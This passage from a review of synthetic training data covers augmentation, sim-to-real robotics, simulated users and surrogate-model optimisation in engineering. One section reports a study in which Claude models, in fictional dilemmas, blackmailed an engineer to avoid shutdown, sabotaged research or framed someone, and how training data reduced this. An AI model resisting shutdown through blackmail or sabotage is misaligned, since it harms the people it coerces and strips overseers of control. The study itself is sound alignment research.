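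Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that affinity and diversity together predict how much an augmentation helps, but neither does so alone. Leaving every photograph unchanged gives a perfect affinity of 1 but adds nothing. Replacing every photograph with random noise gives high diversity because it makes training very hard, but the model learns nothing about photographs. The researchers expect new real photographs to score high on both measures.

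Realism and variety tend to conflict. *DivAug* (2021) reports that more diverse augmentations have somewhat lower affinity, and suggests that the best compromise may lie somewhere between the extremes. Noisy copies of 14 compressors would be at one extreme, with high affinity and little diversity.

Affinity depends on what a particular model responds to, unlike the similarity measures for images, so it isn't quite the same as realism. A purple cat is unrealistic, but a model that ignores colour would classify it correctly, so the alteration would have an affinity of 1. A low affinity can also mean that the alteration made the label wrong, as when turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9.

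Altering training data can leave artefacts that a model learns by mistake. CutMix, for example, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and mixes the two labels. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, argue that learning such artefacts can stop accuracy from rising as more synthetic data are added. The pasting step determines which photograph each pixel came from. Ordinary training discards this information, but their method uses it to penalise the model whenever pixels from one photograph influence the score for the other's label. The method requires no extra labelling.

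### Do artificial changes predict natural ones?

A model can be robust to artificial shifts, such as a blur or a new colour applied by a program, without being robust to natural ones, such as a different room, camera or object. The robot experiments allow a direct comparison of the two.

Jin and colleagues tested ten training sets, the seven in the table above and three more combinations of factors. Their ranking by average performance across the five tasks was the same in simulation and on the real robot. Tests with artificial changes were therefore a good guide to which training set was best, much as error on generated pictures predicted how image classifiers ranked on photographs.

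Simulated results were a poor guide to how well the real robot would do. In a task where the robot hits a block with a hammer, varying all five factors raised success from 17% to 49% in simulation but only from 0% to 11.5% in reality. The agreement in ranking may also depend on the choice of tests, because the simulated and real tests covered similar kinds of change, such as new backgrounds and lighting.

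*SO-101 Bench* (2026), a set of robot tasks with matched simulated and real versions, shows the same pattern. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Of 67 paired attempts with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation. One policy put an object into a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones, largely because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and moved when touched. More variety in colour or lighting wouldn't have revealed this error in the bin's mass.

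### Training a language model on cases like the test

For text, the closest counterpart to realism is training on cases that resemble the situations of interest. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, had found that Claude sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, including one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several kinds of training data on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing somebody for a crime.

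Some of the data closely resembled the test. Claude generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a goal and an unethical way to reach it, and the group kept only responses in which the AI declined to use it. In a second version, the AI also explained its ethical reasoning. In a third, quite different kind of data, a person facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice, and the AI has no decision of its own to make. Dataset sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

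| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, AI declines and explains why | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data matched the best test-like data with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens, and it also generalised better. In Anthropic's broader automated audit, other AI systems probe a model for many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on test-like scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour on the held-out audit measures, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on test-like scenarios. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more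 often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

This resembles a surrogate that scores well on more samples from its own generator. An engineer who trains on cases like those in the test also can't rely on the test as a warning, because a low score is no longer much evidence about performance in other situations.

Most of the benefit of the advice data seems to have come from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, only slightly lower than with no added data. The quality of the answers therefore mattered more than how closely the questions resembled the test, and the experiment doesn't show that unfamiliar situations are better training data in themselves. For a fairer comparison, the answers to the test-like scenarios would need to be rewritten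 in the same way.

Variety also helped on its own. Kutasov and colleagues added more varied instructions, and descriptions of software tools that the model never needed, to ordinary training conversations in which a user makes a harmful request. Reinforcement learning on the enlarged mix gave a small but significant improvement on the three scenarios. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers say they don't fully understand why some of these methods work, and that their audits can't rule out misbehaviour elsewhere.

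### Simulated users

Developers of AI agents also use language models to simulate customers, because hiring people for every test is slow and expensive. The results are only meaningful if these simulated users are realistic. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons with real users were still scarce. Two groups published such comparisons in 2026.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight, with the same AI agent that 31 simulated users had dealt with. They compared the two groups on style, sharing of information, requests for clarification and reactions to mistakes. For each feature with value M among simulated users and H among people, the score is

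200 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

If people express frustration in 20% of conversations and simulated users in 5%, the score is 40. An overall index from 0 to 100 combines the four averages with the agreement on task success and on ratings of the agent. The best simulated users scored 76.0 on this index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

Simulated users were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all the necessary information at the start, showed little real uncertainty and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that inflates agents' success rates. Real customers differ from one another, so the simulated users' lack of variety also made them less realistic.

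The gap between simulated users and people was much smaller for task success than for behaviour. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and measured the average difference in success rate within each group of tasks. It was 8 percentage points between separate groups of people and about 10 between people and the closest simulated users. An unrealistic simulated customer can therefore be good enough for estimating success rates but not for learning how an agent copes with an angry customer. Better models weren't reliably better at imitating people, and four models trained specially to do so scored only 47 to 67.

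Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for similar shopping tasks. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 points depending on which language model played the customer. Simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest, so subtracting a constant wouldn't correct the bias. They were also worse substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other speakers, so a developer who relied on them could miss failures that mainly affect those customers.

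### When each one helped

Realism helped most when the researchers knew the target and had little or no real data from it. Training on repainted pictures of one particular room more than doubled a robot's success rate. Real recordings already in the training set supplied much of the realism that the synthetic data lacked, and even loosely related simulations then helped if there were enough of them.

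Variety helped where the real examples had gaps, as with objects in the middle of the table, or where nobody could predict what the scene would look like. It worked best when it changed something that affects the correct answer. Moving the camera or the table changes the movement a robot has to make, whereas changing the wallpaper mainly teaches it to ignore wallpaper. In text, an explanation of why blackmail is wrong applies to more cases than a refusal does.

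Variety doesn't correct errors in the labels. If a bin has the wrong mass, changing its colour doesn't correct the mass, and a simulator with the wrong friction gives misleading labels however realistic its images look. An engineer whose simulator differs from reality can tell the model which data are simulated, as Wei and colleagues did, but this requires at least some real measurements.

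## How can failure on real designs be found before use?

Engineers can find many failures before use by testing a model on real designs, on whole families of designs missing from its training data, and on the designs that an optimiser picks. Even a perfect score on a small real test doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. After 14 successes out of 14, for example, up to about 19% of real designs could still fail. Scores that flag unfamiliar designs also help, but they miss some errors and can't reveal a faulty simulator.

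### Building the test sets

Which designs to hold out depends on what the model is for. A manufacturer that only adjusts existing compressors can test on new variants of them. One that plans a new product line needs to split the data by baseline design, as in the car experiments. If the new machines will also be larger than any in the data, it should hold out the largest machines available.

A real test design is most useful when it has two labels, one from the simulator and one from a measurement. Suppose the surrogate predicts an efficiency of 84% for a real compressor, the simulator gives 80% and a test rig gives 78%. The surrogate is four points above the simulator, and the simulator is two points above the measurement. Better-placed training samples could reduce the first error but not the second. With only the measurement, the engineer would know that the prediction is six points too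 high, but not how much of that error comes from the surrogate and how much from the simulator.

A random test set also contains very few high-performing designs. In the artificial example with ten parameters, a random test set of 10,000 would include only about three designs that score above 0.8. A surrogate could be badly wrong about all three with hardly any effect on its average error. The engineer can test the surrogate on such designs by running the optimiser on it, simulating the designs the optimiser picks and reporting its errors on them separately.

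### What a small real test can prove

Suppose a model fails on a share q of real designs, where failure might mean an efficiency error above two points. If the engineer tests n designs drawn independently from the real ones, the chance that the model gets all of them right is (1 − q)^n. The largest failure rate still consistent with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a score only 5% of the time:

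(1 − q)^n = 0.05

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 14 designs, 0.05^(1/14) is about 0.807, so q is about 19.3%. The table gives this upper limit for other test sizes and for tests with one failure.

| Independent real designs | Upper limit after no failures | Upper limit after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 14 | 19% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

If a model has no failures in a larger test of n designs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, though the true rate may well be much lower. Small tests are also good at exposing severe problems. A model that fails on half of all real designs has only a 1 in 16,384 chance of passing a test of 14 designs without a failure.

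The calculation is valid only if the designs are independent. The compressor study's 40,000 noisy copies would give a limit below 0.01% if each counted separately, but they represent only 14 machines. If machines from the same publication tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to six independent tests, and the limit rises to 39%.

Using the test set to choose a model also weakens the evidence. A model with a 10% failure rate has a 23% chance of a perfect score on 14 designs. If an engineer tries 20 such models and their failures are unrelated, at least one will almost certainly get a perfect score. The engineer therefore needs some real designs for choosing the model and others for the final test.

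### Deciding whether a synthetic dataset helps

It takes less data to show that one model beats another than to show that a model rarely fails, because both models can make predictions for the same designs. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?*, use this to decide whether adding a synthetic dataset to a real one improves a model. They train one model on the real data alone and another on both, then calculate for each real test example

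δ = error without synthetic data − error with synthetic data

A positive δ means that the synthetic data helped on that example. The test assumes that if the synthetic data make no difference overall, a gain of any size is as likely as a loss of the same size. In that case, randomly flipping the signs of the differences should give averages similar to the actual one. If nearly all the flipped averages are lower, the synthetic data probably help. For instance, if the error falls on each of 14 designs, only one of the 16,384 possible sign patterns gives an average as high as the actual one.

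An ordinary test of this kind requires the number of test examples to be fixed in advance. An engineer who keeps adding examples until the result looks convincing will get too many false positives. Tao and colleagues avoid this by treating each random flip as a bet at fair odds, starting with a wealth of 1. Wealth grows when the flipped average is below the actual one and shrinks otherwise. The engineer concludes that the synthetic data is useful when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted false-positive rate.

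For α = 0.1, the target is 10. With the group's settings, b wins in a row multiply wealth by (b + 1) × (27/28)^b, which passes 10 at the nineteenth win. If wealth within a batch of test examples falls to half, the test drops that batch and carries the remaining wealth to a new one, which is 20% larger by default.

Because the odds are fair, expected wealth never rises if the differences are symmetric around zero. The chance that wealth ever reaches 10 is then at most 10%, however long the engineer continues.

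This guarantee needs test examples drawn independently from the real distribution, which a handful of famous machines may not be. To conclude that the synthetic data help, the engineer must also assume that they do no harm on average. Both this assumption and the symmetry could easily fail for design data. Suppose the synthetic data reduce the error by 1 unit on 95% of real designs but raise it by 30 on the other 5%. The average error rises, yet a test of 14 designs has a 49% chance of including none of the harmed ones, in which case the engineer would wrongly conclude that the data help.

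An older sequential test bets directly on the average difference and needs neither assumption, but it requires a known maximum for the error and usually more data. Tao and colleagues compared the two tests on predicting maps of radio signal strength. They made 196 synthetic datasets by ray tracing at various levels of accuracy, 123 of which improved the model. After 50 accurate test maps, the new test had found 57 of the 123, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. The older test had found only four after 400 maps.

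Running the new test for longer raised the share of useful datasets it found from 46% to 51%, but also raised its false-positive rate to 9.6%. Because the test still missed 49% of the useful datasets, a negative result is only weak evidence that a dataset is not useful. In a second task, scheduling data packets on a wireless network, the test found 66% of the useful datasets after 16 test episodes and 78% after an average of 88.

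Whether a dataset helped also depended on the measure of error. When the group scored the maps by how well they identified areas with a strong signal, only 93 of the 196 datasets helped. All the "real" test data came from simulations or artificial distributions, so the method still needs to be tested on physical measurements.

### Why an optimiser makes errors worse

An optimiser selects designs with good predictions, and a prediction can be good because the design is good or because the surrogate is wrong. Suppose 1,000 compressors all have the same true efficiency, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The compressor with the highest prediction will, on average, look 3.2 points more efficient than it is. With a million compressors, the figure is about 4.9 points, so searching more designs increases the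 overestimate.

Optimisers make the problem worse because they tend to move towards the edges of the design space, where training samples are often sparse and the surrogate's errors are larger.

In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, Yeh (2026) measured the effect on power modules, the electronic switches used in electric cars. The designs varied in the thicknesses of three layers and the choice of ceramic. Yeh trained surrogates on 48 simulated designs, tested them on 12 others, ran several optimisers and then simulated 13 of the designs they selected.

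The surrogate for warping had a test R² of 0.99, and its predictions for the selected designs were within 1.1% of the simulation. The surrogate for solder strain had an R² of about 0.83 but was wrong by up to 33% on the selected designs. The surrogate for ceramic stress was already poor on the test set, with an R² of about 0.31, and it underestimated stress by up to 26%. It predicted about 9.6 megapascals for one selected design, apparently better than the lowest value in the data, 10.6, but the simulation gave 13.0.

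For one optimiser, 82% of the best designs had at least one thickness within 1% of its limit. Adding the 13 simulated designs to the training data reduced the average stress error from 14.0% to 6.7% on four other designs that neither surrogate had trained on. At the designs with the lowest predicted stress, the error fell from about 26% to 10%, but another round of simulations barely reduced it further. Some of the remaining error may come from the simulator, because a finer mesh changed the stress by up to 16% in either direction.

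*EngiBench* reports a similar failure with a power converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another. Surrogates predicted the voltage gain and the ripple, or unwanted fluctuation in the output, of a circuit with 18 components in a fixed layout. The researchers used these predictions to search for the best trade-offs between gain and ripple, then re-evaluated the resulting designs with a circuit simulator. In all ten runs, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the predicted and simulated results had the same distribution.

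They attribute this largely to the ripple, whose extreme values make it hard to predict. The failure occurred even though the surrogates were ensembles, which average the predictions of several models.

In *HFORD*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) design inductors and transformers for radio chips. They describe an "optimization illusion", in which a surrogate can be accurate on held-out designs and still lead the search to a layout that misses its target in a full electromagnetic simulation. They say this happens outside the region covered by the training data, especially near the limits of performance. In their illustration, the predicted and simulated curves have similar shapes, but the simulated peak is far enough from its predicted position to miss the target.

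To cover those limits better, they choose half of the training designs by Latin hypercube sampling and the other half for unusual performance. Each new design in the second half is one whose predicted performance is as far as possible from that of any design already in the data. They simulate every chosen design before adding it, so a wrong prediction leads to a useful correction. They also simulate the final layout and resume the search if it fails.

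Checking only the final design can miss a better one found earlier in the search. In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026), the researchers recorded the leading candidate at every step and re-evaluated all of them with an accurate solver. Choosing from these candidates gave the highest share of successful designs, so the surrogate had ranked some good designs below worse ones found later.

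### Scores that warn of unfamiliar designs

If an engineer can't simulate every candidate, a score can indicate which predictions to distrust. In *Beyond the training set*, Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to distinguish a surrogate's training data from the designs an optimiser produced. They used the classifier's probabilities to estimate a density ratio, which is the score. A high score means that designs like the candidate are much more common in the search than in the training data. An engineer can calculate the score without labels for the new designs.

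The group, at Dyno Therapeutics, tested the score on the protein shells of viruses that carry genes into cells. They started searches from nine proteins, ran each for 15 steps and lab-tested about 5,000 designs from all stages. The surrogate had a low error on held-out training data, but its error rose sharply during the search. Most of the late designs didn't form working viruses, although the model had predicted that all of them would.

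The classifier's score rose with the error. Disagreement within an ensemble of surrogates, the usual alternative, didn't track the error well and was worse at separating working from failed viruses. The group then simulated choosing 100 designs for testing by discarding those with high scores and taking the ones with the best predictions from the rest. Filtering by the classifier's score consistently gave a better top design than filtering by ensemble disagreement, and the 100 chosen sometimes included the best design of all.

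The group could compare cut-offs only because it had already tested every design. An engineer has to choose a cut-off before testing, and a strict one discards good new designs along with bad predictions. The score also becomes uninformative if the classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly, a weakness it shares with the proxy A-distance.

Later methods mostly use such measures to restrict the search itself. For example, *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) requires each candidate design to stay within a fixed distance of its 20 nearest training neighbours, then checks the selected wings with 60 new simulations.

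Flight conditions matter as well as shape. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) requires the surrogate to be reliable only under the conditions each aircraft meets in its own manoeuvres, because requiring reliability under all conditions would reject good designs over situations they never encounter.

Distance between design vectors may not reflect the differences that affect the surrogate's predictions. For metal microstructures, *Deep learning driven framework for optimization of polycrystalline microstructures* (2026) instead measures distance in the surrogate's internal features. The researchers chose a network layer where distance corresponded closely to prediction error, which requires labelled examples to measure the error.

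*Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design* (Fannjiang and Park, 2025) presents a method for choosing among design algorithms and their settings, with a statistical guarantee that the resulting designs meet a target with high probability. The method can also return no algorithm, which is sensible when none is good enough. But the guarantee requires the density ratio between the new designs and the labelled data, which is often unknown (*Is novelty predictable?*, 2023). The ratio then has to be estimated from a fixed set of labelled data, although a computer can generate as many new designs as the estimate needs.

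### Where the warnings fail

A score based only on the inputs can't detect a wrong label or account for a variable missing from the design vector, such as surface roughness. If the simulator is wrong about a common kind of compressor, every design of that kind will look familiar and the surrogate will reproduce the error. Ensembles won't reveal the error either, because all their members train on the same wrong labels.

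*Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (2026) tested whether uncertainty measures could flag requests for impossible performance. On every dataset, the measures were less reliable the closer the request was to the training data. This is a problem for engineers, who often want a design slightly better than any they have.

A warning score that works for one task can fail for another. Many scores were developed for classifiers, where a large raw output usually means the model is confident. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested several on models that predict patients' survival and found that they gave no reliable warning. In these models a large output can mean high risk, and unfamiliar scans tended to raise the predicted risk, so the scores could rate unfamiliar patients as familiar. An engineer should check a warning score on held-out families with known labels before relying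 on it.

### Adapting a surrogate without new labels

Engineers often know which new designs they want to study before they can simulate them. In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) tested whether surrogates improve when given such designs without their simulation results. The benchmark's four tasks are hot rolling of metal, sheet metal forming, electric motor design and heatsink design. For each task, they trained surrogates on one range of an important parameter and tested them on another, non-overlapping range.

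The surrogates trained on labelled designs from the familiar range and on unlabelled ones from the new range. The training objective was

prediction error on familiar designs + λ × distance between the two sets of internal features

where λ controls how strongly the method makes the two sets look alike. The table gives the relative error of the best surrogate for each task, before and after adaptation.

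| Task | Familiar range, before | Familiar range, after | New range, before | New range, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.261 | 0.199 |
| Sheet metal | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.055 |
| Electric motor | 0.059 | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| Heatsink | 0.428 | 0.315 | 0.490 | 0.365 |

Adaptation reduced the error in the new range by about a quarter in every task. But it reduced the error in the familiar range by almost as much, so the extra term may simply have improved the models overall. For the motor and sheet metal, the error differed little between the two ranges even before adaptation. For hot rolling, where the difference was large, the adapted surrogate's error was still ten times as high in the new range as in the familiar one.

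The engineer also has to choose λ, the adaptation method and the surrogate without labels from the new range. They can pick the model with the lowest error on familiar designs, or first weight those errors by the density ratio. In this benchmark the two ranges don't overlap, so the true ratio is zero for every familiar design and the weights have no sound basis.

No selection rule was best for all 13 combinations of task and surrogate. Choosing the model with the lowest error on the familiar range was best in six, one weighted rule was best in four, and another was best in three. The researchers identified the best rule for each combination using labels from the new range, which an engineer wouldn't have, so the results in the table are optimistic. Setinek and colleagues conclude that choosing the model arguably matters as much as adapting it.

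*Stabilizing Test-Time Adaptation of High-Dimensional Simulation Surrogates via D-Optimal Statistics* (2026) adapts the surrogate after training, as new inputs arrive. Its method did better than earlier test-time adaptation methods on all four tasks.

Adaptation can also lower a surrogate's average error while raising its error in the quantity an engineer needs. In the sheet-metal task, it cut the best surrogate's average error in the new range from 0.072 to 0.055, but raised the error in the stress through the middle of the sheet, which engineers use in practice, from 0.032 to 0.132.
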